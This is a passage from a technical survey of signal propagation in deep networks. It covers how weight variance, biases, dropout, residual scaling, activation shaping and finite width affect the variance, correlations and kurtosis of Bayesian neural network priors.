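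Lesser and Chowdhury also found a way to keep the variance constant with smooth activation functions. Each unit in their networks uses either tanh or Swish, chosen independently at random with a fixed probability. The variance map of the mixture is the weighted average of the tanh and Swish maps. Tanh lowers the variance and Swish raises it, so the two effects cancel at some mixing fraction. In networks trained on two sets of small images, test performance peaked near that fraction.

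### Noise moves the critical value

Dropout sets each activation to zero with some probability during training and scales up the ones that remain, so that their average is unchanged. If p is the probability of keeping an activation, the surviving activations are divided by p. The noise factor is then 1/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, and its mean square is 1/p. Pretorius, Van Biljon and colleagues (2018), in *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks*, include this factor in the variance map:

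```
q_l = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2p) q_(l−1)
```

When dropout keeps each unit with probability p and scales the kept units by 1/p, the critical weight variance becomes 2p. With p = 0.6 it is 1.2, and keeping σ_w² at 2 would multiply the variance by 1.67 per layer, or about 165 over ten layers. Pretorius and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 1,000 units per layer, where the variance stayed roughly constant with depth at σ_w² = 1.2. Raising σ_w by 15% made the variance explode, and lowering it by 15% made the variance vanish.

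The same rule holds for any mean-1 noise that multiplies the activations, with 1/p replaced by the noise's mean square. This mean square exceeds 1, so the noise raises the variance and lowers the critical value.

Noise added to the activations behaves like a bias. If the noise has variance s², it adds σ_w² s² to the variance at each layer. Pretorius and colleagues conclude that no critical value exists in this case and that the signal explodes. "Explodes" seems too strong to me for the general case, because at σ_w² = 2 the variance grows linearly, by 2s² per layer, and below 2 the formula gives a finite limit, as it does with biases. Their conclusion that no critical value exists does hold in the sense that no weight variance can pass the input's own variance through unchanged.

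### Residual connections

In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. With one ReLU layer per block, the pre-activations are

```
z^l = z^(l−1) + W^l φ(z^(l−1)) + b^l
```

The new weights have mean zero and are independent of all earlier layers, so the added term is uncorrelated with z^(l−1) and the two variances add. *Stable ResNet* (Hayou, Clerico and colleagues, 2020) shows that the variance grows by a factor of at least 1 + σ_w²/2 per block, and by exactly that factor without biases. Since the factor exceeds 1 for any positive weight variance, no choice of σ_w² is critical. Without biases, σ_w² = 2 is critical in a plain network, but here it doubles the variance with every block, making it about 10^15 times larger after 50 blocks. The mean squared gradient also grows exponentially.

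One remedy is to multiply the added term by a small number λ, which changes the growth factor per block to 1 + λ²σ_w²/2. With L blocks, λ = 1/√L and no biases, the variance grows by a total factor of (1 + σ_w²/(2L))^L, which stays below e^(σ_w²/2) at any depth. For σ_w² = 2, this factor is 2.59 for 10 blocks and 2.69 for 50, and it approaches e ≈ 2.72 as L increases.

The scale can also differ from block to block. Hayou and colleagues prove that the gradients stay bounded as depth grows if the sum of λ² over all blocks stays bounded. Besides 1/√L, they test 1/(√l log(l + 1)), which decreases with the block's position l. With this sequence, adding a block doesn't change the scale of the earlier ones. *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* (2023) uses the 1/√L scaling for ReLU networks without biases, and proves that the order in which width and depth go to infinity then doesn't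 matter.

Many practical residual networks get a similar effect from batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to have variance 1 across a batch of inputs. *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (2020) measured the variance in fully connected linear residual networks. Without normalisation, the variance entering block l was 2^(l−1), as the theory predicts. Normalisation in effect divides the block's signal by √l, so each block added a variance of about 1 and the total grew linearly, to about l at block l.

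In a Bayesian network, the scaling can go into the prior instead of the architecture. *On the infinite-depth limit of finite-width neural networks* (2022) points out that multiplying each of the L blocks by 1/√L is equivalent to dividing the variance of its weights by L. For example, in a residual network with 50 blocks of width 100 and σ_w² = 2, the weights inside the blocks would have a variance of 2/(100 × 50) = 0.0004. Their standard deviation would be 0.02, compared with 1 under a standard normal prior.

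## Why distinct inputs become correlated with depth

Setting σ_w² = 2 and removing the biases keeps the prior variance of a ReLU network constant at any depth, but the correlations between outputs still rise, because without biases they don't depend on σ_w². Every layer raises the correlation between the outputs at any two inputs that point in different directions. In a deep enough network, the outputs at any two inputs of the same length are nearly equal.

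### Iterating the correlation map

Without biases, the correlation map derived earlier is, in terms of c alone,

```
f(c) = [√(1 − c²) + (π − arccos c) c] / π
```

The table shows the results of applying this map repeatedly, starting from two perpendicular inputs (c_0 = 0). The last column gives an approximation for large l, derived below.

| ReLU layers l | Correlation c_l | 1 − c_l | 9π²/(2l²) |
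| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.682 | 44.4 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.506 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.395 | 4.93 |
| 5 | 0.736 | 0.264 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 0.872 | 0.128 | 0.444 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.052 | 0.111 |
| 50 | 0.988 | 0.0121 | 0.0178 |
| 100 | 0.9964 | 0.0036 | 0.0044 |

To see why the correlation never settles below 1, write θ = arccos c for the angle between the two signals. The change in one layer is

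```
f(c) − c = (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π
```

The difference f(c) − c is zero at θ = 0 and grows with θ, since its derivative is θ sin θ/π. So f(c) is larger than c everywhere except at c = 1, and the correlation increases with depth toward 1, the only fixed point.

The slope of the map is f'(c) = 1 − θ/π, twice the probability that a hidden unit is active for both inputs. At c = 1 the slope is 1, so the remaining distance to 1 shrinks only through the next term in the expansion of f around c = 1, and the approach is much slower than exponential. If the slope there were 0.5, each layer would halve the distance once the correlation was close to 1.

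### The rate of approach

For small angles, f(c) ≈ 1 − θ²/2 + θ³/(3π), as the discussion of smoothness showed. Setting this equal to 1 − θ_l²/2, where θ_l is the angle after the layer, gives

```
θ_l ≈ θ_(l−1) − θ_(l−1)²/(3π)

1/θ_l ≈ 1/θ_(l−1) + 1/(3π)
```

Each layer adds about 1/(3π) to the reciprocal of the angle. After many layers θ_l ≈ 3π/l, and since 1 − c_l ≈ θ_l²/2,

```
1 − c_l ≈ 9π²/(2l²)
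```

Hayou and colleagues proved this law in 2019 by the same argument, written in terms of 1 − c instead of the angle. The law is accurate only for very deep networks. In the table, it overestimates 1 − c by a factor of 3.5 at 10 layers, 1.5 at 50 and 1.24 at 100, because it leaves out the starting angle and a correction that grows like the logarithm of l. Replacing l with l + 10 brings the formula within 5% of the iterated values from 20 to 100 layers.

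The law does not depend on the starting angle, so deep kernels also give different pairs of inputs nearly the same correlation. A perpendicular pair reaches correlation 0.494 after two layers, so a pair that starts at 0.494 stays exactly two layers ahead of it. After 50 layers, that pair has correlation 0.9886 and the perpendicular pair has 0.9879.

### What the prior looks like at great depth

If all inputs of the same length have perfectly correlated outputs, a sampled function can't depend on the direction of the input. Since f(cx) = c f(x) for c > 0, the function must be proportional to the input's length. *On the Selection of Initialization and Activation Function for Deep Neural Networks* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2018) describes the limiting function as C‖x‖, where C is a constant that varies randomly between draws of the weights. At the critical value, C has variance 2/d. The function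 is a cone, with the same slope along every ray from the origin. This shape starts to appear in the paper's sampled network with 20 layers of 100 units.

At moderate depth, the outputs at distinct inputs are correlated but not identical. For mutually perpendicular inputs of equal length, with the prior variance scaled to 1, the output at each input is distributed as the sum of a Gaussian variable shared by all the inputs, with variance c_L, and an independent one with variance 1 − c_L. The shared part accounts for 87% of the variance after 10 layers and 98.8% after 50. The difference between the outputs at two such inputs has standard deviation 0.51 after 10 layers, 0.16 after 50 and 0.085 after 100. If the observation noise has standard deviation 0.1, the differences after 100 layers are typically smaller than the noise.

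This is compatible with Holzmüller and Schölpple's result that, on a sphere, ReLU kernels of every depth correspond to the same set of functions. For a deep kernel, that set still includes functions that vary with direction, but the prior gives them very little variance.

### Biases make the approach exponential

Suppose that σ_w² is below 2, the biases have positive variance, and both inputs have already reached the limiting variance q* = σ_b²/(1 − σ_w²/2). Dividing the covariance recursion by q* gives

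```
1 − c_l = (σ_w²/2) (1 − f(c_(l−1)))
```

Since f(c) is at least c, each layer multiplies the distance between the correlation and 1 by at most σ_w²/2. This happens because every input receives the same biases, which make up nearly all of the signal as the input's contribution dies away. With σ_w² = 1, a pair of inputs that starts uncorrelated reaches a correlation of 0.986 after five layers and 0.9996 after ten. At the critical value without biases, reaching 0.9996 takes more than 300 layers.

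The sampled functions tend to constants in this regime, so even their dependence on the input's length disappears. Hayou and colleagues plotted samples from ReLU and tanh networks in this regime, with 20 layers of 300 units, and the outputs were almost flat. They state the exponential rate for every σ_w² below 2, but it holds only with biases. Without biases, the weight scale cancels out of the correlations, which approach 1 at the slower 1/l² rate while the variance vanishes.

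At σ_w² = 2 with biases, the variance grows linearly with depth, so each layer's bias contributes a shrinking share of the signal. For inputs of equal length, the correlation c_l at layer l then satisfies 1 − c_l ≈ 9π²/(8l²), a quarter of the gap without biases.

### Order and chaos in tanh networks

Physicists' methods for large random systems supplied the general theory of how correlations travel through deep networks, and its first subject was tanh. Since the variance in a tanh network soon settles to the same value q* for every input, only the correlation goes on changing. Poole and colleagues showed that its behaviour depends on the slope of the correlation map at c = 1:

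```
χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ'(√q* z)²]        (z standard normal)
```

χ₁ is also the average factor by which one layer multiplies the squared length of a small perturbation. In the ordered phase, where χ₁ is below 1, nearby inputs draw together and all inputs end up with correlation 1. In the chaotic phase, where χ₁ is above 1, nearby inputs separate and every pair approaches the same correlation c* < 1, however similar the two inputs were. The edge of chaos is the set of variances at which χ₁ = 1. For tanh, it is a curve with one critical σ_w² for each σ_b².

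The two phases arise because biases and large weights have opposite effects. Biases are the same for all inputs and make them more correlated, while large weights push pre-activations into the curved parts of tanh, which makes them less correlated. As σ_w² grows, c* falls towards 0. Poole and colleagues sent a circle of inputs through random networks with 1,000 units per layer. In the ordered phase the circle contracted towards a point, and in the chaotic phase it became a tangled curve whose total curvature grew exponentially with depth.

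Both phases are bad priors when the network is deep. The ordered phase gives constant functions, while the chaotic phase gives functions that jump between neighbouring inputs, so an observation at one input is no more informative about a close neighbour than about a distant one.

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, worked out how many layers this takes. Close to the fixed point the distance |c_l − c*| shrinks as e^(−l/ξ_c), where ξ_c is called the depth scale. In the ordered phase

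```
ξ_c = −1/log χ₁
```

In the chaotic phase the slope at c* takes the place of χ₁. For tanh with σ_b² = 0.05, the formulas give:

| σ_w² | Limiting variance q* | χ₁ | Depth scale ξ_c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 3.6 layers |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 16 layers |
| about 1.76 | 0.56 | 1 | infinite |

An infinite depth scale doesn't mean that the correlations stay put. It means that they approach 1 more slowly than any exponential.

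To test whether the depth scale matters for training, Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks with 10 to 300 layers and σ_w² between 1 and 4 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Networks could be trained when their depth was below roughly 6ξ_c, regardless of dataset, optimiser or training time. By that rule, networks with the settings in the first two rows of the table could be trained with up to about 22 and 95 layers. They did not explain the factor of six. In random networks with 240 layers of 300 units, gradients vanished in the ordered phase and exploded in the chaotic phase.

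*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) criticizes this literature for never defining "signal propagation" and for in effect treating a change in correlation as a loss of signal. The criticism is fair for training, since a later layer can in principle magnify small differences. It applies less to a Bayesian prior, where the correlation between outputs is itself the quantity of interest and determines how much observing the output at one input reveals about the output at another.

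### Why ReLU networks have no chaotic phase

The analysis of Schoenholz and colleagues assumes that the variance converges to a limit, so, as they note, it doesn't cover unbounded activation functions such as the ReLU. The slope formula still gives χ₁ = σ_w²/2, because half of the hidden units are active. Above σ_w² = 2, small differences between inputs grow, as in a chaotic tanh network. But each layer also multiplies the variance of the signal by σ_w²/2, so the differences never grow relative to the signal. In a tanh network the variance stays at q*, so a growing difference lowers the correlation.

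A ReLU network with σ_w² above 2 thus has exploding variance, but its outputs still become perfectly correlated. If the network has biases, their share of the growing signal fades, and the correlation map approaches that of a network without biases. Lee and colleagues describe two phases, one with bounded variance and one with unbounded variance, with all pairs of inputs becoming fully correlated at every σ_w² and σ_b².

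The ReLU edge of chaos is correspondingly small. Hayou and colleagues point out that it is empty under the usual definition, because at σ_w² = 2 the variance has no limit that is the same for all inputs. They therefore use a weaker definition, which requires a bounded variance and a slope of 1. Only the point σ_w² = 2, σ_b² = 0 meets both conditions without letting the variance vanish. He and colleagues had already recommended this point based on variance alone.

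Schoenholz and colleagues showed that any amount of dropout removes the edge of chaos in tanh networks. One input passed through two different random masks gives two different signals, so a correlation of 1 can't persist. Dropping 1% of the units was enough to limit trainable depth to about 100 layers. For a ReLU network that keeps each unit with probability p and uses the variance-preserving σ_w² = 2p, the correlation map becomes p f(c). With p = 0.9, its fixed point is 0.63. The correlation between any two inputs approaches that value with depth, so dropout prevents full correlation but still erases the differences between pairs.

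### Degeneracy in other deep kernels

Activation functions other than the ReLU also have this problem. Lee and colleagues report that Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2016) proved in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks* that the kernels of fully connected networks become degenerate when one composes the same activation function infinitely many times.

Duvenaud and colleagues found a similar failure in 2014 for deep Gaussian processes, in which each layer is a random function drawn from a Gaussian process and applied to the previous layer's output. *Characterizing Deep Gaussian Processes via Nonlinear Recurrence Systems* (2020) summarises their argument. The model's matrix of derivatives is the product of its layers' matrices, and as layers are added, the output can vary in fewer and fewer directions. The sampled functions become flat and can't fit data. The same paper finds that some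 kernels, such as spectral mixture kernels, avoid the problem.

*Thin and Deep Gaussian Processes* (2023) plots sampled covariance matrices in which all points become highly correlated as layers are added. Giving each layer a linear mean function instead of a zero mean fixes this, because each layer then passes its input upward along with the random part, as in a residual network. *Support Collapse of Deep Gaussian Processes with Polynomial Kernels* (2025) finds an analogous problem with variance. For a range of polynomial kernels, deep models either concentrate around the zero function or produce ever larger functions, and the range of settings between these outcomes narrows as the model grows.

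### Smooth activation functions

One remedy is to replace the ReLU with a smooth function and choose the variances on its edge of chaos. The ReLU's kink produces the θ³ term in the correlation function, which corresponds to (1 − c)^(3/2). Smooth functions have (1 − c)² as the first term after the linear one, and this is much smaller near c = 1. The same reasoning as before then gives

```
1 − c_l ≈ β/l,    β = 2 E[φ'(√q* z)²] / (q* E[φ''(√q* z)²])
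```

For tanh at the edge point in the table above, β is about 6. After 200 layers, the formula gives a correlation 0.03 below 1, compared with 0.001 below 1 for the ReLU.

Hayou and colleagues trained networks with 200 layers of 300 units on MNIST. Initialised on the edge, tanh reached 97.2% test accuracy, ELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU) 97.6% and the ReLU 93.6%. All three stayed at chance level when initialised in the ordered phase. Hayou and colleagues conclude that a Bayesian network needs both initialisation on the edge and a smooth activation function to have a non-degenerate prior. That is too strong for unlimited depth, because β/l also goes to zero. Smoothness delays the degeneracy, but the prior stays informative only if β grows with the depth.

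They show that β goes to infinity along the edge as σ_b goes to zero, and recommend choosing σ_b so that β is close to the number of layers. However, lowering σ_b also shrinks the output. For Swish, their 2018 paper lists edge points with a limiting variance of 2.13 at σ_b = 0.5 and 0.14 at σ_b = 0.1. Murray, Abrol and Tanner (2021), in *Activation Function Design for Deep Networks*, found that networks trained best when the bias variance was small but not too small. They propose bounded activation functions that are exactly linear on an interval around zero. Their bound on how fast inputs become correlated depends on the ratio of σ_b² to the squared size of that interval, so widening the interval can improve the bound without shrinking the biases.

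Smooth functions also bring the costs met earlier: numerical integration for most of their kernels and, with tanh, the loss of the input's length.

### Shaping the activation function to the depth

*Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* introduced a second approach, Deep Kernel Shaping, which adjusts the activation function to the network's depth. The method replaces φ(x) with γ(φ(αx + β) + δ) and solves for the four constants. Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, describe the conditions: variance 1 must be a fixed point of the variance map, the map's slope there must be 1, perpendicular inputs must stay perpendicular through the entire network, and the slope of the whole network's correlation map at 1 must equal a modest constant such as 1.5.

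The ReLU can't meet all four conditions. Since φ(αx) = αφ(x), rescaling its input does the same thing as rescaling its output, and one of the four constants is wasted. Zhang and colleagues turned to the leaky ReLU, with a slope of α for negative inputs. Scaled to preserve variance, it has the correlation map

```
f_α(c) = c + κ (f(c) − c),        κ = (1 − α)²/(1 + α²)
```

Each layer moves the correlation by a fraction κ of the ReLU's step. Setting α = 0 gives the ReLU, and α = 1 gives a linear unit, which leaves the correlation unchanged. With a fixed α between these values, the correlation still approaches 1, but more slowly, because κl replaces l in the 1/l² law. Zhang and colleagues instead choose the slope α based on depth, so that perpendicular inputs have a set correlation η after the last layer, usually 0.9 or 0.95. For η = 0.9, α is about 0.43 for 50 layers and 0.57 for 100. They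 prove that with η fixed, the correlation map of the whole network converges to a well-behaved function as depth increases.

A correlation of 0.9 is still high. An ordinary ReLU network reaches it after about 12 layers, so this choice keeps the kernel of a 100-layer network close to that of a 12-layer one. A lower η separates inputs better but makes each unit more linear, and Zhang and colleagues warn that η very near 0 makes the whole network nearly linear.

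They tested the method by training convolutional networks without shortcuts or normalisation on ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset. The table gives the percentage of validation images classified correctly after 90 passes through the data. K-FAC is an optimiser that uses approximate curvature information, and SGD is plain stochastic gradient descent.

| Layers | Optimiser | ReLU, σ_w² = 2 | Shaped leaky ReLU | Standard residual network |
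| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | SGD | 63.7 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| 50 | K-FAC | 72.6 | 74.6 | 76.4 |
| 101 | SGD | 41.6 | 70.0 | 77.9 |
| 101 | K-FAC | 71.8 | 74.2 | 77.8 |

Shaping removed most of the loss of accuracy with depth, but the networks were still less accurate than residual ones. Doubling the training time with K-FAC cut the gap at 50 layers from 1.8 points to 0.6. SGD needed just over twice as many passes as K-FAC to reach the same accuracy. These experiments show that a better-behaved kernel at initialisation helps gradient descent, which is only indirect evidence that a shaped network makes a good Bayesian prior.

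### Scaled residual branches

Residual connections slow the rise of the correlations because each block adds a partly new signal to an unchanged copy of its input. Hayou and colleagues proved that in an unscaled residual ReLU network, the gap between the correlation and 1 still shrinks as 1/l², as it does in a plain network. With σ_w² = 2 and no biases, each block moves the correlation half as far as a plain layer does, so the network needs about twice as many layers to reach the same correlation. Its variance also doubles at every block.

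Multiplying the new signal in each of L blocks by 1/√L, the scaling that keeps the variance bounded, also bounds the correlations. Each block then moves the correlation by 1/(L + 1) of a plain layer's step:

```
c_l = c_(l−1) + (f(c_(l−1)) − c_(l−1))/(L + 1)
```

Perpendicular inputs have a correlation of about 0.25 after 50 blocks, and adding more blocks while adjusting the scale to match barely changes that figure. A scale that doesn't depend on L, like a fixed leaky slope, only delays the correlation's approach to 1. The two remedies are closely related, since Zhang and colleagues prove that a leaky ReLU network has the same correlation map as a residual ReLU network with suitably weighted shortcuts.

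The drawback for the prior is that depth adds almost no nonlinearity. A single plain ReLU layer raises the correlation of perpendicular inputs to 0.318, more than all 50 scaled blocks do together. Shortcuts also take memory, because a network must store each block's input until the addition at the end of the block. Zhang and colleagues put this at about 40% of the memory that ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, uses for intermediate signals.

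## What finite width changes

The variance map is exact at every width, but it gives an average over draws of the weights. In a finite network the size of the output also varies from one draw to the next, and this variation builds up with depth. In a deep, narrow network, the average can be dozens of times larger than what most individual draws show. (Finite width also lets the hidden layers adapt to data, but that affects the posterior, not the prior.)

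### A Gaussian with a random variance

Take a ReLU network without biases, with L hidden layers of width N, and one nonzero input x. As noted earlier, the output is exactly Gaussian for fixed activations in the last hidden layer, with a conditional variance, Q_L, that changes from draw to draw. Statisticians call such a Gaussian with a random variance a scale mixture:

```
f(x) = √Q_L × ζ        (ζ standard normal, independent of Q_L)
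```

*Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same representation for networks with several outputs, which all share one random variance.

The same holds at every hidden layer. Given the conditional variance Q_(l−1), the pre-activations that enter the next ReLU are √Q_(l−1) times independent standard normal variables ζ_j. Since φ(cz) = cφ(z), the factor comes out of the sum:

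```
Q_l = Q_(l−1) R_l,        R_l = (σ_w²/N) Σ_j φ(ζ_j)²        (j = 1, …, N)

Q_L = q_0 R_1 R_2 … R_L
```

The distribution of R_l doesn't depend on Q_(l−1), so the L factors are independent and identically distributed. The starting value q_0 = σ_w²‖x‖²/d is not random because the input is fixed.

### Kurtosis

A standard normal variable has second moment 1 and fourth moment 3. The ReLU keeps half of each, so φ(ζ)² has mean 1/2 and mean square 3/2. Its variance is 3/2 − 1/4 = 5/4, which is 5 times its squared mean. Averaging over N independent units divides this relative variance by N, so each factor R_l has relative variance 5/N. Independent factors multiply their mean squares:

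```
E[R_l²] = (E[R_l])² (1 + 5/N)

E[Q_L²] = (E[Q_L])² (1 + 5/N)^L
```

Because f = √Q_L ζ, the fourth moment of f is 3E[Q_L²] and its variance is E[Q_L]. The kurtosis is therefore

```
kurtosis = 3 (1 + 5/N)^L
```

Noci and colleagues derived the same formula from the exact density, with L − 1 in the exponent because their L counts weight layers. At width 100 the kurtosis is 3.15 with one hidden layer, 3.47 with three, 4.89 with ten and 34 with fifty, against 3 for any Gaussian. The weight variance cancels, so rescaling the prior cannot make the output more Gaussian; that requires changing the architecture.

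If the widths differ, each hidden layer multiplies the kurtosis by its own factor 1 + 5/N_l, so the narrowest layers increase it most. Three hidden layers of widths 100, 2 and 100 give a kurtosis of 11.6, compared with 3.47 for three layers of width 100.

Depth also strengthens the dependence between outputs. The squares of two outputs of the same network have correlation (m − 1)/(3m − 1), where m = (1 + 5/N)^L. At width 100, this correlation rises from 0.023 with one hidden layer to 0.31 with fifty, close to its upper limit of 1/3.

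Biases can stop the build-up, because every layer adds the same constant to Q, which dilutes the fluctuations from earlier layers. With σ_w² = 0.8 and σ_b² = 0.2, the values Matthews and colleagues used in their convergence experiment, the kurtosis at width 100 settles near 3.03 as depth grows. Their choice of variances therefore made deep networks look unusually Gaussian.

### The exact density

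The product formula gives a quick way to sample the output. If K of the N units in a layer are active, the sum of their squared activations (for unit variance) follows a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom, and K is binomial with probability 1/2. Sampling therefore requires only a binomial and a chi-squared draw per layer, plus a normal draw at the end. With 50 layers of width 100, that is 101 random numbers instead of about half a million weights.

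At a fixed input, a ReLU layer with K active units acts like a layer of K linear units. Noci and colleagues and, independently, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2021), in *Exact marginal prior distributions of finite Bayesian neural networks*, used this to derive exact formulas for the prior density. The prior of a ReLU network at one input is a mixture of the priors of narrower linear networks, one for each combination of active-unit counts across the layers, weighted by binomial probabilities.

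With one hidden layer, the component with two active units is a Laplace distribution, e^(−|f|/κ)/(2κ), where κ is ‖x‖ times the standard deviations of the weights in the two layers. The component with one active unit is a Bessel function that is infinite at zero. With more layers, the components are Meijer G-functions, a broad family that includes exponentials and Bessel functions. This family is useful because integrating the product of two members gives another member. Noci and colleagues start their proof from the Gaussian density of the first pre-activations, multiply it by the conditional Gaussian of the next layer, integrate out the lower layer, and repeat.

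The formula has one term for each combination of the numbers of active units in each layer, so three layers of width 100 need a million terms. For narrow networks, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan compared the formula with histograms of 10^8 random draws and found perfect agreement.

One component isn't a density at all. With probability 2^(−N), all N units of a layer are inactive at x, and then everything above that layer is zero. The network therefore outputs exactly zero with probability

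```
1 − (1 − 2^(−N))^L
```

Under the prior, the probability that at least one hidden layer is entirely inactive at an input x is 0.27 for ten layers of width 5 and 0.05 for fifty layers of width 10. For fifty layers of width 100 it is about 4 × 10^−29, so the effect matters only for very narrow networks. When a layer is inactive, the output is constant near x because no information about the input passes that layer, and in a network without biases the output is zero.

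### The tails

How fast the tails decay depends on depth but not on width, which instead affects how far out the heavy tails begin. The output has the tails of a product of L + 1 Gaussian variables, one per weight matrix. The most likely way for such a product to reach a large value ρ is for every factor to be about ρ^(1/(L+1)), which has a probability of roughly exp(−cρ^(2/(L+1))) for some constant c. The tail is exponential for one hidden layer and decays like exp(−c√ρ) for three. Vladimirova and colleagues proved bounds of this form, and Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan recovered them from the exact moments.

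This limits approximations that add corrections in powers of 1/N to the Gaussian density. For an output of variance 1, the first such correction is

```
p(f) ≈ (Gaussian density) × [1 + (5L/8N)(f⁴ − 6f² + 3)]
```

Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan derive the corresponding series for linear networks, where the coefficient is L/(4N). For the ReLU they state 5/4 in place of 1/4, but matching the kurtosis of 3 + 15L/N to first order requires 5/8. The correction lowers the density between about 0.74 and 2.33 standard deviations from zero and raises it elsewhere.

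With three hidden layers of width 100, the first-order correction raises the Gaussian density at zero by about 6%. At four standard deviations it multiplies the density by 4, which is too large a change for the approximation to be reliable. Adding more terms doesn't fix the tails, because a Gaussian times a polynomial always decays much faster than the true density.

The exact densities also cover only one input at a time, in networks without biases. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan rely on the prior's rotational symmetry and say it is unclear how to extend the method to biases or several inputs.

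### When depth grows with width

The infinite-width theorem holds the depth fixed. Noci and colleagues instead let the depth grow with the width as L = c + γN^β, with c and γ constant. They scale the network so that the output has variance 1, and find three cases:

- **Depth grows more slowly than width (β < 1).** All moments converge to those of a standard normal variable. Since its moments determine the normal distribution uniquely, the output also converges in distribution to a Gaussian.
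- **Depth grows in proportion to width (β = 1).** The moments converge to those of XY, where X is standard normal and log Y is an independent normal variable with mean −5γ/4 and variance 5γ/4. The kurtosis tends to 3e^(5γ).
- **Depth grows faster than width (β > 1).** The variance remains 1, but every higher even moment goes to infinity.

In the proportional case, the proof shows only that the moments converge. That does not establish convergence in distribution, because nobody has shown that the moments of XY determine its distribution. A log-normal distribution, for example, shares all its moments with other distributions.

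For one input and no biases, the product formula makes the logarithm of Q_L a sum of L independent terms, each with mean about −5/(2N) and variance about 5/N at σ_w² = 2. With L = γN, the central limit theorem implies that the sum becomes normal as N grows, with mean −5γ/2 and variance 5γ, which is the distribution of log Y². If depth grows faster than width, the mean of the logarithm falls to minus infinity faster than its standard deviation grows, so the output at x tends to zero in almost every network, even though the output's variance over all networks remains 1.

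Noci and colleagues tested the mixture at width 100 and depths from 1 to 50, setting γ to the ratio of depth to width and drawing 10,000 networks for each empirical distribution. As depth increased, the distributions moved away from the Gaussian but still matched the mixture closely. At γ = 0.5, the mixture has a kurtosis of 36.5, close to the exact value of 34.4 for 50 hidden layers of width 100.

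The kurtosis thus depends mostly on the ratio of depth to width, L/N. It is 3.83 for five hidden layers of width 100 and 3.85 for fifty of width 1,000.

### Mean and typical variance

At σ_w² = 2 every factor R_l has mean 1, so the mean of Q_L stays at q_0. Most individual networks still lose variance with depth. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, illustrates this with a quantity that starts at 1 and that each layer multiplies by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. Its mean stays at 1, but in a network with equal numbers of each factor it falls by 1% every two layers, since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. A few networks with mostly 1.1s keep the mean from falling.

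The typical variance, exp(E[log Q_L]), describes the usual network better. For a factor 1 + ε with small ε, log(1 + ε) ≈ ε − ε²/2, so the average logarithm is about minus half the relative variance. With a relative variance of 5/N this gives

```
typical variance ≈ q_0 exp(−5L/(2N))        at σ_w² = 2
```

With 96 hidden layers of width 64, the typical variance is about 0.02 times the mean. The table gives more cases, and its last column uses the log-normal approximation.

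| Width N | Hidden layers L | Typical variance ÷ mean variance | Networks with Q_L above the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3 | 0.93 | 42% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.78 | 36% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.29 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.88 | 40% |
| 64 | 96 | 0.02 | 9% |

Under the same approximation, about 0.3% of the networks in the last row account for half of the prior variance. These are the networks with Q_L more than 40 times the mean. A simulation with 1,000 draws would include about three of them, so its estimate of the prior variance would be unreliable and usually too low.

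To keep the typical variance constant, the average logarithm of R_l must be zero, which requires

```
σ_w² ≈ 2 exp(5/(2N))
```

This is 2.05 at width 100 and 2.08 at width 64. Strictly, the average of log R_l is minus infinity, because the whole layer is inactive with probability 2^(−N), and R_l is then zero. Caesar excludes this event, includes all higher-order terms, and obtains 2.082 at width 64.

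No weight variance preserves both quantities. At the corrected variance, the mean grows by a factor of exp(5/(2N)) per layer, or about 43 over 96 layers of width 64. The correction also does not reduce the spread between networks, and the logarithm of Q_L still has a standard deviation of √(5L/N), or 2.7 in this example.

Whether to preserve the variance or the typical value depends on the purpose. The typical value matters for training, which starts from a single draw. A Bayesian prior includes all draws, and the posterior can give more weight to the rare large ones if they fit the data better. When L/N is large, however, the variance alone describes the prior poorly, because most sampled functions are much smaller than it suggests and a few are much larger.

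### A growth rate for leaky ReLU networks

Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle (2026), in *Optimal Initialization in Depth*, proved precise versions of these statements for leaky ReLU networks without biases, at any fixed width. If X_l is the vector of activations after l layers, then (1/l) log‖X_l‖ converges with probability 1 to a constant λ, the Lyapunov exponent, so the norm grows or shrinks like e^(λl). They also proved a central limit theorem for log‖X_l‖, whose fluctuations around λl grow like √l.

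Successive changes in log‖X_l‖ are not independent in general, since each depends on the direction of the previous layer's vector. The proof shows that the influence of this direction decays exponentially with depth. It also relies on the property φ(cz) = cφ(z) for c > 0, which ensures that each change does not depend on the vector's length. Simulated tanh networks, which lack this property, did not follow the central limit theorem.

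For Gaussian weights the exponent has an explicit formula, a one-dimensional integral. For a slope α on the negative side and large N, it gives

```
λ ≈ ½ log(σ_w² (1 + α²)/2) − C_α/(4N),      C_α = (5 − 2α² + 5α⁴)/(1 + α²)²
```

C_α, the relative variance of one squared activation, is 5 for the ReLU and 2 for a linear unit. Under He scaling the logarithm is zero and λ is negative at every width. Because λ describes the norm, the variance changes at twice this rate, which gives the −5/(2N) above as α goes to zero.

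The exact exponents for a slope of 0.01 under He scaling show how strong the effect is in narrow networks:

| Width N | λ under He scaling | Typical norm after 100 layers, relative to the start | σ_w² at which λ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | −0.214 | 5 × 10^−10 | 3.07 |
| 16 | −0.088 | 1.5 × 10^−4 | 2.38 |
| 64 | −0.020 | 0.14 | 2.08 |
| 1,024 | −0.001 | 0.9 | 2.00 |

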